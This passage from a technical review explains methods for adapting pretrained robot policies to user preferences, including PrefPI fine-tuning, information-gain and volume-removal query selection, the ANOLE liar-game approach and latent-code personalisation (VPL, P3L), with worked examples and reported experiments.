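In the real-robot test, an arm had to move a cube onto a plate. The VLA π0.5 couldn't do this at first, so Rho and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations before starting PrefPI.

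| Preference | Labelled runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube higher | 150, over 3 rounds | 10.7 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Finish sooner | 150, over 5 rounds | 19.8 s | 10.8 s |

Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. Three more rounds of the height experiment added only 0.6 cm. In a third experiment, which rewarded throwing the cube, PrefPI made the throws about 4.5 times as long.

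The height result may not be far outside the original policy's range. The standard deviation of the starting policy's detours was 27.2% of their average, or about 2.9 cm if the figure refers to carrying height. The final average would then be roughly three standard deviations above the starting average. If heights followed a bell curve, about one run in 1,000 would reach that height, so the original policy could produce it, but a user would be unlikely to see it in the first batch of 50.

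The shifts in simulation were larger relative to the starting variation. PrefPI raised the maximum height of a bowl by 65% over 320 runs, while the standard deviation of the starting policy's detours was 6.8% of their average. The size of the change is uncertain because the paper's introduction and results section disagree. The introduction gives a rise from about 15 cm to 37 cm, which is nearly 150%. It also gives an increase in a plate's sideways movement from 4 cm to 12 cm, which is 200%, whereas the results section reports 106%. When the preference was for speed, PrefPI made the robot 25% to 38% faster on three tasks within 400 runs.

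The more aggressive simulated runs lost 20% to 30% of their task success. In most experiments, success stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change in style. A user could therefore stop early and accept a smaller change to keep the robot more reliable.

A program, rather than a person, ranked the simulated runs, using measurements such as the greatest height of the bowl while the arm was holding it. Rho and colleagues don't say who ranked the real runs. Time and height are easy to measure, and ranking by measurement avoids the inconsistency of a person's choices. The experiments show that PrefPI can change a robot's behaviour given a clear ranking, but not how well it works with an ordinary user's judgements.

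### Comparison at equal label budgets

Rho and colleagues also used simulated arms to compare PrefPI with DPO, FDPP, DSRL and filtered imitation, which trains the policy to copy the preferred runs. Every method started from the same diffusion policy and received new labels for the same number of runs in each round. FDPP and DSRL also updated their reward models each round.

The starting policy rarely produced the behaviour that three of the preferences called for: moving a can's final position further in a given direction, finishing the can task faster, and taking a larger detour on the way to lifting an object. PrefPI produced the largest shift on both can tasks. DPO shifted the policy less, though in the right direction, and filtered imitation and DSRL changed it little.

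FDPP beat PrefPI on the lifting task, LiftDetour, with a larger detour and a higher success rate. PrefPI's success rate there fell to about 30%, too low to be much use for the task itself. But FDPP did worse on the other two tasks and barely improved speed. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues designed FDPP to score single moments, which reveal little about how fast the arm is moving.

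The methods had equal label budgets, but other conditions differed. FDPP collected 50 unlabelled runs per round on top of the 50 labelled ones, while DSRL trained only on the labelled runs, without the extra practice it had in its original experiments. DPO was unstable until Rho and colleagues limited how much it could gain by making rejected runs less likely. Shan and colleagues had found the same weakness. These changes seem reasonable, but a specialist in either method might have got better results from it.

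The ranking was different when the wanted behaviour was already common. In another test, the starting policies succeeded about half the time and the only preference was for success. PrefPI and filtered imitation did best, with imitation slightly ahead on two of the three tasks. This fits the theory, because at w = 1 the formula gives exactly the distribution of the selected runs. If the first batch contains several runs that the user likes, copying them may be enough.

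### Variety in the starting policy

In LiftDetour, where PrefPI did badly, the starting policy produced detours of almost the same size. Across 250 runs, the average detour was 1.90 cm and the standard deviation was 0.022 cm. The top 40% of runs on a bell curve average about one standard deviation above the mean, so the selected runs would have differed from the average run by about a fifth of a millimetre. A program can rank runs that differ this little, but a person watching the arm couldn't. If the standard deviation on the real arm was 2.9 cm, the same selection would have given a difference of nearly 3 cm.

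Theory also predicts that variety speeds up improvement. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when a model repeatedly retrains on its own selected outputs, its expected reward rises each round in proportion to the variance of that reward, so selecting among equally good runs brings no improvement.

Ordinary imitation can produce a policy whose actions vary little. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that the actions of a single pretrained policy clustered tightly, while three policies trained separately on the same data together covered a wider range. A company could perhaps collect preferences by showing users runs from several such policies, although the paper instead used them to train a reward predictor.

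Pretraining can also build variety into the policy. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a group of simple predictors on resampled demonstrations and added noise to the training actions wherever the predictors disagreed. The policy then tried more options where the demonstrations gave little guidance and stayed precise elsewhere. With ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 practice runs, a real arm improved from 7 to 13 successes out of 20, compared with 3 to 5 for ordinary imitation. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere helped less in most of the simulated tests. These experiments measured success, not preferences, but both kinds of adaptation require a policy that produces good options to choose from.

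Rho and colleagues tested the effect on preferences directly. They trained two versions of π0.5 to carry a bowl to a stove, each on 100 computer-generated demonstrations in which the carrying height averaged 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for one version and from 14 to 16 cm for the other. They then used PrefPI to make both versions carry the bowl higher, and repeated the experiment three times.

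| Starting policy | Height reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| High variety (12.5–17.5 cm) | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| Low variety (14–16 cm) | about 20 cm | about 50% |

The high-variety policy had seen higher carries in training, but that doesn't fully explain its lead, because it ended 6.5 cm above its highest demonstration, while the other policy ended 4 cm above its own. Rho and colleagues suggest that a wider range of demonstrations helps the policy stay competent at new heights and gives guidance a clearer direction.

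The test covered one task, and the extra variety was in height, which was also what the preference concerned. It doesn't show whether demonstrations at many speeds would help a user who wants the bowl carried higher. To make its robots adaptable in this way, a manufacturer may therefore have to guess what users will care about before it records the demonstrations.

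## Measuring how much a question would reveal

Forty runs of a pretrained policy make 780 pairs, but a user may only have the patience to compare ten. The robot would learn a lot about what the user wants from some pairs and nothing from others. To choose between them before asking, it needs to measure its current uncertainty and predict how each possible answer would change that uncertainty.

### Beliefs and entropy

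A belief is a probability distribution over the rewards that the user might have. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the belief gives a probability b(ω) to each set of weights ω. When the user gives answer q to query Q, the robot updates this belief by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example with two possible users:

new b(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × b(ω)

Here P(q | Q, ω) is the probability, usually calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, that a user with weights ω would give answer q to question Q. The sign ∝ means that the robot then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

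Suppose again that the user is equally likely to be hurried or careful. The robot offers a fast path that takes 4 seconds and passes 10 cm from the laptop, and a slow path that takes 8.4 seconds and stays 50 cm away. With the same weights as before, the hurried user picks the fast path with probability 0.9 and the careful user with probability 0.1. If the user picks the fast path, the chance that they are hurried rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

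Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely users give an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. A 90% chance of one and a 10% chance of the other give 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. The question about the fast and slow paths would therefore reduce the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, whichever path the user picks.

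### Information gain

The information gain of a query is this reduction, averaged over the possible answers. Measuring it on the belief itself is awkward, because there are endlessly many possible weights. A comparison has only two answers, so it is easier to calculate the same quantity from those:

information gain = H(predicted answer) − average of H(answer | ω)

H(predicted answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. H(answer | ω) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's reward exactly, and it is averaged over the robot's belief about ω. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the user's choices, which no answer can remove. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the user's reward.

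For the fast and slow paths, the robot averages the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance of each answer, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it knew which user it had, 0.47 bits would remain. The information gain is 0.53 bits, the same as before.

Now suppose the two paths are a millimetre apart. Either user would pick each path half the time, so the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. It would still have 1 bit if it knew which user it had, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

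The gain is also 0 if both users prefer the same path equally strongly. A path that is 4.4 seconds quicker and 4.4 cm further from the laptop scores 2.2 points higher for both users, so each picks it 90% of the time. The question is easy to answer, but the answer doesn't help tell the users apart.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues that choosing questions by this measure makes them easier for people to answer as well as more useful to the robot. A question scores well only if the robot is unsure of the answer and the user would be sure.

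Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain the same trade-off geometrically in *Improving through Interaction*. Once the robot has a fairly good estimate of the weights, it is most unsure about options the estimate scores equally. The user finds these easiest to compare when their features are far apart. For example, if the robot thinks the user has the careful user's weights, a path of 4 seconds at 10 cm and one of 9 seconds at 30 cm both score −0.6. The user's choice between them would show whether the robot has the right exchange rate between time and distance. Comparing tied options helps the robot learn, but Dennler and colleagues point out that late in the process it can mean showing the user options they don't much like.

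### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced volume removal, the main earlier criterion, which aims to rule out as many possible weights as it can with each answer. To allow for users' mistakes, the robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights by how likely those weights made the answer. If users never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate every set of weights that ranks the two trajectories the other way.

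Before rescaling, the total probability falls from 1 to P(q), the probability that the robot had predicted for the answer. The answer has therefore removed a volume of 1 − P(q). Averaged over the possible answers, the volume removed is

volume removed = Σ P(q) [1 − P(q)] = 1 − Σ P(q)²

With two options, this is highest when the robot gives each answer a 50% chance. It doesn't depend on why the answer is uncertain. The table compares the two criteria on four questions, including the direct and wide paths from earlier.

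| Question | Hurried user picks the first | Careful user picks the first | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close, or slow and wide | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 0.50 |
| Direct, or wide | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.33 bits | 0.49 |
| Two near-identical paths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Quicker and wider, or slower and closer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 0.18 |

Volume removal scores the useless question about near-identical paths as highly as the best question, and slightly above the one about the direct and wide paths. This is because an answer to the useless question halves the probability of every set of weights. That removes half the volume, but rescaling the probabilities restores the robot's original belief exactly. Ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume without changing that belief.

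Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice always gets the highest possible score. Their proof squares each user's choice probabilities before averaging over users, but the definition averages first. The theorem holds either way, but the order changes the scores of other questions. Squaring first would give the best question in the table a score of only 0.18.

Volume removal still worked well enough in practice to become the dominant method. Sadigh and colleagues found that it learned rewards for a simulated car faster than methods that didn't choose their queries actively. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes volume removal's success to imperfect optimisation. The search for the best query usually stops at a local optimum, a query that scores higher than similar queries but not higher than all others, and that query is often more informative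 than the true optimum.

### How the two criteria compare in experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared the criteria on four simulated problems: an abstract control system, a car on a highway, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each problem, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated answers to the queries with Bradley–Terry noise. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four problems.

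Information gain also led to fewer mistakes than volume removal. Depending on the problem, the simulated users picked the lower-reward option an average of 2.8 to 3.5 times per run with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 times with volume removal. Random queries produced only slightly more mistakes than information gain did, so much of the advantage in ease comes from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal produces.

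Letting users answer "about equal" helped both methods. The model assumes a user is likely to do so when the rewards differ by less than a threshold. With the researchers' threshold of 1, the hurried user would choose the fast path 77% of the time, "about equal" 19% and the slow path 4%. The option raises the information gain from the question from 0.53 to 0.58 bits. It also keeps two identical trajectories from getting the top score for volume removed, though they come close, at 0.64 out of a possible 0.67. Learning was still slower with volume removal than with information gain.

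The researchers then tested both methods with real people, using 15 participants for the car and the tossing machine and 12 for a physical Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They said they could not tell the options apart more often with volume removal, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing machine.

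At the end, participants compared two motions for the car and two for the tossing machine, each optimised for the reward one of the methods learned. They preferred the motions from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison on the physical arm because optimising its motion took too much computation. The arm experiment is therefore evidence of how easy the questions were to answer, but not of whether the robot behaved better.

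The conditions also favoured consistent answers, because participants ranked the features by importance before they started. Someone adapting a robot at home probably wouldn't do that. Both criteria also depend on the assumed model of how people choose, so a poor model could lead to the wrong questions being asked, which matters most when the user will answer only a few.

### Demonstrations before queries

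A user can also show the robot what they want, for example by steering the arm past the laptop once. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined the two kinds of input in a method called DemPref. A demonstration ξ sets the robot's starting belief:

b(ω) ∝ P(ω) × exp(β ω · Φ(ξ))

where P(ω) is the belief before the demonstration, Φ(ξ) lists the demonstration's features, and β controls how far the robot trusts it. The robot then asks queries to refine this belief. Demonstrations are rich in information but often clumsy, because robot arms are hard to steer. A choice between two trajectories tells the robot less, but people can usually make it more accurately.

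Bıyık and colleagues prove that the demonstration should come first if the robot chooses queries by information gain. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the user gives it, since it doesn't depend on the robot's questions, but the robot can use what it learns from the demonstration to choose better questions. If a demonstration has already shown that the user avoids the laptop, the robot can ask how far away to stay instead of whether to avoid it.

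The argument is sound for one question. For several questions, it assumes that picking the best question each time gives at least as much information in total as any other sequence, which isn't guaranteed. In simulations, asking 15 questions after a demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than asking them before it.

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than its timing. In simulation, one demonstration plus 10 queries taught the robot as much as 30 queries alone for the car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for the reaching arm. But on the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and the poor ones misled the robot.

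In a study on the physical arm, 15 people trained the robot either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 queries. They thought the robot did the task better with queries and preferred that system for future use (p < 0.05), but they didn't find it significantly easier. Each query took about 45 seconds to generate using volume removal, and several people complained about the wait. The study compared DemPref with demonstrations alone, so it doesn't show how much the demonstration improved the queries.

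The same reasoning applies to any information the robot receives without asking. A user may have already given a pretrained robot a spoken instruction, or pushed its arm last week. The robot should update its belief with this information before it chooses its first question.

### Computing the gain in practice

The belief over weights rarely has a simple formula, so the robot represents it with random samples. A standard algorithm called Metropolis–Hastings moves step by step through the possible weights and spends more time where the belief is higher. With M samples, the information gain is approximately

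(1/M) Σ P(q | Q, ω) log₂ [ P(q | Q, ω) / P(q) ]

where the sum runs over the samples and the possible answers, and P(q) is the average of P(q | Q, ω) over the samples. For the two mug users, M is 2 and each user contributes 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which is again 0.53 bits.

The robot then needs candidate questions to score. In their main experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and calculated their features once. Before each question, they scored every pair with 100 samples. That takes 50 million evaluations of the choice model, which a computer can do quickly.

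For a robot carrying coffee, the pretrained policy's own rollouts are the natural source of candidate questions, because random actions would make poor ones. But if the policy is likely to produce only a narrow range of behaviors, even the best candidate may reveal little about the user's preferences.

Ideally the robot would plan a whole sequence of questions, since the best second question depends on the first answer. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With a pool of 500,000 questions, planning two questions ahead by brute force means searching the pool again for both answers to every possible first question, which requires evaluating 500 billion follow-up questions. Each further step multiplies the work by a million. Researchers therefore use a greedy method, which picks the question with the highest immediate gain, updates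 the belief and repeats.

It is unclear how far greedy selection falls short of the best plan. The 2019 paper included a proof that it comes close, but Bıyık and colleagues stated in 2020 that information gain has no such guarantee. The difficulty is that an answer can make the next question more valuable.

In the mug example, after the user picks the fast path once, the robot assigns a 90% probability to the user being hurried, and asking the same question again has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. If the user then picks the slow path, the probability returns to 50% and the expected gain to 0.53 bits.

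The same effect complicates deciding when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They describe this rule as optimal, but their proof considers only sequences of questions fixed in advance.

Suppose we subtract 0.25 bits from the gain of each question to account for the user's time, and the robot is 90% sure that the user is hurried. Under the rule, the robot stops, because another question would gain only 0.21 bits. But the answer has an 18% chance of being a surprise, and a further question would then gain 0.53 bits. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, has an expected net gain of about 0.01 bits. This is only slightly better than stopping, so the rule still seems a sensible approximation here. A harder practical problem is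 deciding how many bits ten seconds of someone's time is worth.

Generating a new question after every answer can also keep the user waiting. The *APReL* library from Bıyık and colleagues can prepare several at once, but choosing the highest-scoring questions produces near-duplicates, most of which become redundant after the first answer. One remedy is to start with a larger set of high-scoring questions, find the two most similar, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until the batch is small enough. Batching shortens the wait, but the user may have to answer more questions because the robot can't use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions.

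### Ensemble disagreement for neural rewards

Sampling works for a few weights, but a neural reward model may have over 100,000. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar where the user's answers determine the reward, but differ elsewhere because of the different starting points. The spread of predictions therefore roughly measures the robot's uncertainty.

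The simplest way to use an ensemble is to let the networks vote. If a fraction p of them score trajectory A higher and the rest score B higher, the disagreement is

p (1 − p)

The variance of the votes measures how much a question would reveal. It is highest, at 0.25, when the votes split evenly, and the robot asks about the pair with the most disagreement. Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017.

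A vote doesn't record how strongly a network favours its choice, so a split vote can reflect noise in the user's answers rather than ignorance about the user. Suppose ten networks compare two nearly identical paths, and five give A a 51% chance of being chosen while five give it 49%. The vote splits evenly and disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.25, even though every network predicts that the user will choose almost at random. The information gain is only 0.0003 bits. If the networks instead predicted 90% and 10%, disagreement would still be 0.25, but the gain would be 0.53 bits.

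Voting can also miss a useful question. If half the networks give A a 95% chance and the other half 55%, they all vote for A, so disagreement is 0. But the user's answer would help show how strong the preference is, and the information gain is 0.17 bits. Calculating information gain from the networks' probabilities avoids both problems and needs no extra training.

In experiments, though, voting has done well. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared disagreement with information gain, using both ensembles and single networks with randomly disabled units, and found that disagreement within an ensemble gave the best results. All the queries came from recorded trajectories, so the robot needed no new trials.

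One possible explanation is that information gain relies on accurate probabilities from the networks, while voting relies only on their ranking each pair correctly. A network trained on a few dozen answers may be far too confident. Near-identical pairs may also be rare in a varied set of recordings. They would be more common among rollouts of a policy that does nearly the same thing every time, so voting would be riskier there.

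Shin and colleagues also found that many standard tests couldn't distinguish good rewards from bad ones, because replacing every reward with zero or another constant trained a policy about as well as the true reward did. They therefore chose tasks where the reward mattered. In one, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. From a small number of comparisons, the robot learned to circle the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full lap.

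## Choosing questions when answers may be wrong

A robot can adapt with very few answers if pretraining has already prepared it for many kinds of user. One way to prepare it is to give the policy a latent code as an extra input. The code might determine, for example, whether the arm takes the direct path past the laptop or the wide one. The policy's weights stay fixed during adaptation, so the robot only has to find the right code, and each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining codes. But if the robot discards every code that disagrees with an answer, a single mistake by the user can eliminate the right one.

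*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with ANOLE, a method that chooses its questions on the assumption that a few answers will be wrong.

### How ANOLE searches for a code

In pretraining, a simulated robot practises many versions of a task, such as running at different speeds. Each version has its own small range of codes, which the system learns along with the policy. ANOLE also trains a preference predictor, which takes a code and two trajectories and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate which trajectory a user with that code would choose. The training answers come from the simulator's true rewards, so this stage needs no human answers.

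When a user arrives, ANOLE follows these steps:

1. It samples a set of candidate codes from the ranges it learned in pretraining.
2. It draws 100 random pairs of recorded trajectories and asks the user about the most useful pair.
3. It compares the user's answer with the answer that each candidate implies, and adds one to a candidate's mismatch count if the two differ.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of questions, then runs the policy with the candidate that has the fewest mismatches.

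Choosing the candidate with the fewest mismatches gives the same result as Bayes' rule if all candidates start equally likely and the user errs at a fixed rate below half. At an error rate of 20%, a matching answer is four times as probable as a mismatching one, so each extra mismatch makes a candidate a quarter as likely. But the count ignores the predictor's confidence, so it penalizes a candidate that gives the user's answer a 49% chance as much as one that gives it a 1% chance.

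### A guessing game with lies

ANOLE chooses its questions using ideas from a game that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently. One player thinks of a number, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie a limited number of times. Without lies, finding one number among a million takes 20 questions. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) gives a strategy that needs 25 when one lie is allowed.

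In 1968, Elwyn Berlekamp introduced a way to measure how much uncertainty remains in such a game. Suppose the robot will ask K questions in total and the user will give at most E wrong answers. After k answers, Berlekamp's volume is

V = Σ [ C(K−k, 0) + C(K−k, 1) + … + C(K−k, E−m) ]

where the sum runs over the candidates, m is a candidate's number of mismatches so far, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A candidate with more than E mismatches contributes nothing. For each remaining candidate, the formula counts the ways to place the remaining lies among the questions still to come, an interpretation given in *The Renyi-Ulam pathological liar game with a fixed number of lies*.

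Suppose the robot has two candidate codes, one for a hurried user and one for a careful user, and can ask three questions. At most one answer will be wrong. Each question offers a fast path close to the laptop or a slow path far from it, so the two candidates always imply opposite answers. At the start, each candidate contributes C(3, 0) + C(3, 1) = 4 to the volume, for a total of 8.

| Answers so far | Hurried: mismatches | Hurried: volume | Careful: mismatches | Careful: volume | Total volume |
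|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Fast | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fast, fast | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast, slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast, slow, fast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the first answer had been "slow", the volume would also have been 4, with the two users' numbers swapped, so the original 8 splits into 4 and 4. Two matching answers are enough to decide, because the other candidate would need two lies. If the first two answers disagree, the third decides, so the procedure is best of three. A real robot should use three different pairs of paths, since a user who misjudges a pair once may misjudge it again.

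The volumes after the two possible answers always add up to the volume before the question. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) states the same conservation law for the original game. Because the total is fixed, ANOLE looks for the most even split by choosing the pair for which the larger of the two possible volumes is smallest. In the example, a question to which both candidates imply the same answer would split 8 into 6 and 2, so ANOLE would prefer a question to which they imply different answers.

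The definition printed in the ANOLE paper counts mismatches only up to the previous answer. With that count, both candidates would still have no mismatches after the first answer, so the volume would be 6 whichever path the user chose, and the two possible volumes would add up to 12 instead of 8. Every question would also receive the same score, because the score would not depend on the new answer. The proof in the paper's appendix includes the current answer, as the formula and table here do.

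### The cost of tolerating mistakes

Allowing for mistakes reduces the number of candidate codes that the robot can tell apart. Ren and colleagues used ten questions and allowed for up to two wrong answers. Each candidate therefore starts with a volume of 56, the number of ways that at most two of ten answers can be wrong (1 + 10 + 45). Ten answers can halve the total volume ten times, so the total can start no higher than 1,024 if they are to reduce it to 1. ANOLE therefore samples 18 candidates (1,024/56, rounded down). If users never erred, the same formula would allow 1,024.

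The tests used errors that were independent from one question to the next, so there could be more than two. With a 20% error rate, more than two of the ten answers will be wrong 32% of the time. ANOLE can still pick the right code in those cases, since that code only needs to have the fewest mismatches, but the reasoning behind the volume no longer guarantees that it will.

### ANOLE's experiments

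Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated locomotion tasks. Depending on the task, the robot had to find out whether to move forwards or backwards, how fast to go, which direction to take or where to stop. Most of these tasks vary the robot's goal rather than how the user wants it to reach that goal. The speed tasks come closest to a user preference.

A program answered the robot's ten questions using the true reward, but flipped each answer with 20% probability. ANOLE outperformed two simpler strategies that used the same pretrained policy. Greedy binary search ignored every candidate that had mispredicted even one answer and tried to split the rest in half. The other strategy asked about random pairs. ANOLE also beat two versions of PEARL, an earlier method adapted to use a neural network that infers the code directly from the answers. One of those versions had trained on answers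 with the same 20% error rate, so training with errors was not enough to match ANOLE.

When the answers had no errors, greedy search did as well as ANOLE. ANOLE's advantage over greedy search grew with the error rate, which is good evidence that it came from tolerating mistakes. But ANOLE also did worse when the answers had errors.

In a test with human answers, participants watched moving points that represented the robot's trajectories and chose the one that better followed an arrow. Each of three tasks had 20 runs of ten questions. The average error rate was 6.2%. If errors were independent, only about 2% of runs at that rate would have more than two wrong answers.

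The researchers could measure this error rate because they had assigned the goal. When a person chooses between two ways to carry a mug, there is no assigned goal to check their answer against, and they may be unsure what they want. The test also did not compare ANOLE with greedy search or random questions, so it shows that people could use the method but not that its choice of questions helped them.

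### What kind of mistakes people make

ANOLE is most useful against slips that can happen on any question, such as pressing the wrong button. Ren and colleagues also tested it with answers that instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, under which most mistakes occur between options of similar value. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, so mistakes were rare, and ANOLE did about as well as greedy search and random questions.

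People can also repeat a mistake because they overlook something. For example, a careful user may watch the arm's speed but forget to check its distance from the laptop. With the careful user's weights from earlier, the user has a 90% chance of choosing the wide path over the direct one when considering both features, but a 69% chance of choosing the direct path when considering only time. If the user kept overlooking the laptop, ANOLE could settle on the hurried code with few mismatches, because the wrong answers would be consistent with one another.

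*Asking Smarter Questions* models the user's inattention directly. For each query, the robot makes an assumption about which features the user will pay attention to and removes the others from the choice formula. If it assumes the user will consider only speed, the answer doesn't change its estimate for distance. This avoids treating inattention as a preference, but the robot has to guess correctly what the user noticed.

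Another approach is to ask questions that people are less likely to get wrong. *DAPPER* trains several policies for a four-legged robot and asks people to compare trajectories from different policies, choosing pairs that they should find easy to tell apart.

### A code that stands for a user

In ANOLE's experiments, each code represents a version of a task, whereas *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a code to represent a person. The paper's method, variational preference learning (VPL), learns from many users' comparisons, which must be grouped by user.

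VPL trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder takes a set of one user's answers and produces a distribution over codes z. The reward model takes a code and a state, and predicts how much that user likes the state. Training minimises

L = −log P(chosen over rejected | z) + β KL( q(z | answers) ‖ p(z) )

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is a shared distribution over codes, and β balances the two terms. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the code as an extra input. The second term keeps different users' codes within a common region, so a policy can be trained on codes drawn from that region before any new user arrives. At run time, the encoder turns the new user's answers into a code, and the policy acts on it without further training.

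Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so some codes produced much larger rewards than others, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. Poddar and colleagues replaced each state's reward with the state's average probability of being preferred to other states in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved the policies' success on the simulated navigation and manipulation tasks.

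VPL chooses the set of questions with the highest information gain about the code. To score a set, it calculates the encoder's output for every possible pattern of answers, which means four patterns for two questions and 256 for eight. VPL does this once, after training, so every user gets the same short questionnaire, whatever their first answers are. The calculation treats every pattern of answers as equally likely, which could overrate a question that nearly everyone answers the same way.

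Poddar and colleagues report that chosen questions performed as well as random ones with half as many queries. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that about two chosen questions performed as well as eight random ones, which would be a fourfold reduction.

The researchers tested VPL on simulated robots that navigated a maze, moved a box, delivered a bowl and tidied a kitchen. The users were programs, and their preferences mostly concerned where something should end up. VPL adapted to individual users, while a single reward model averaged their preferences or followed the majority. In a separate experiment with language models, the researchers flipped 25% of the answers given to the encoder to see how well VPL tolerated mistakes. It still predicted preferences better than the alternatives, and asking more questions improved its predictions. This experiment does not show how well a robot would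 behave after the same mistakes.

### When the code stops carrying information

A reward model can learn to ignore the user code, a problem called posterior collapse. The robot then behaves the same way whatever the user answers, so better questions can't help. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found this collapse in language models trained with VPL. It attributes the collapse partly to noisy answers, which make the codes unstable, and partly to the reward model fitting the data well enough without the codes. To check for the problem, the researchers reversed all of a user's choices and looked at whether the encoder produced a different code. If the code stays the same, it can't distinguish two people with opposite tastes.

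*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) also reports collapse in simulated control tasks. Its alternative, P3L, first learns a list of features for each trajectory. For every comparison in the training data, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's features from the chosen one's, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. One direction might separate fast motions from slow ones. P3L keeps both ends of each direction, since people may want either.

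A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets. P3L averages the log-probabilities that each direction gives to the user's answers, exponentiates each average, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two directions have averages of −0.2 and −1.2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. P3L can use any number of answers, whereas VPL's encoder for control tasks needs a fixed number, so Kalra and colleagues had to train a separate model for each questionnaire length. P3L also doesn't need to know who gave each training answer. But it trains a new policy for each user by reinforcement learning, while VPL does its reinforcement learning in advance.

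Grouping users also avoids relying on a precise personal code. Kim and colleagues compared their grouping method, PREC, with a version of VPL on simulated walking robots and found that PREC served users better when labels were scarce. They argue that a few dozen labels were not enough to determine each user's code.

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz et al., 2026) replaces comparisons with spoken or written requests. Its policy takes a style code, and training makes the distance between two codes proportional to the difference between the motions they produce. A language model receives descriptions of the two ends of the range, such as "gentle" and "firm", and picks a code to suit the request. If the first choice is wrong, the user can easily correct it by asking for a bit more pressure, for example, and the model moves the code along the range. The researchers tested this on simulated wiping,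 using 30 demonstrations at five heights, and on a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt.

### Users outside the training range

All these methods assume that the new user resembles the users or behaviours in the training data. ANOLE samples codes only from the ranges it learned in pretraining, because the policy's behaviour is unpredictable elsewhere. ANOLE also assumes that the robot's dynamics have not changed. VPL trains its policy only with codes from the shared distribution, and *TacStyle* limits the language model to codes within the learned range.

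Kalra and colleagues tested this assumption by leaving one kind of user out of training and then asking a user of that kind 30 questions. The table shows how often each method predicted the user's other choices. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Simulated task | Users | VPL | P3L, annotators known | P3L, annotators anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Familiar | 67% | 85% | 79% |
| Driving | Left out of training | 43% | 81% | 78% |
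| Reaching | Familiar | 52% | 93% | 94% |
| Reaching | Left out of training | 42% | 100% | 94% |

P3L performed well with the new users. VPL did poorly, but on the reaching task it was already close to chance for familiar users, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for its low score there. The new users' preferences were also only partly new. The training data may not include anyone who wants the arm to reach left, but P3L can still adapt to such a user if it has learned the direction that separates left from right. A preference that depends on something the features don't capture would be harder to accommodate.

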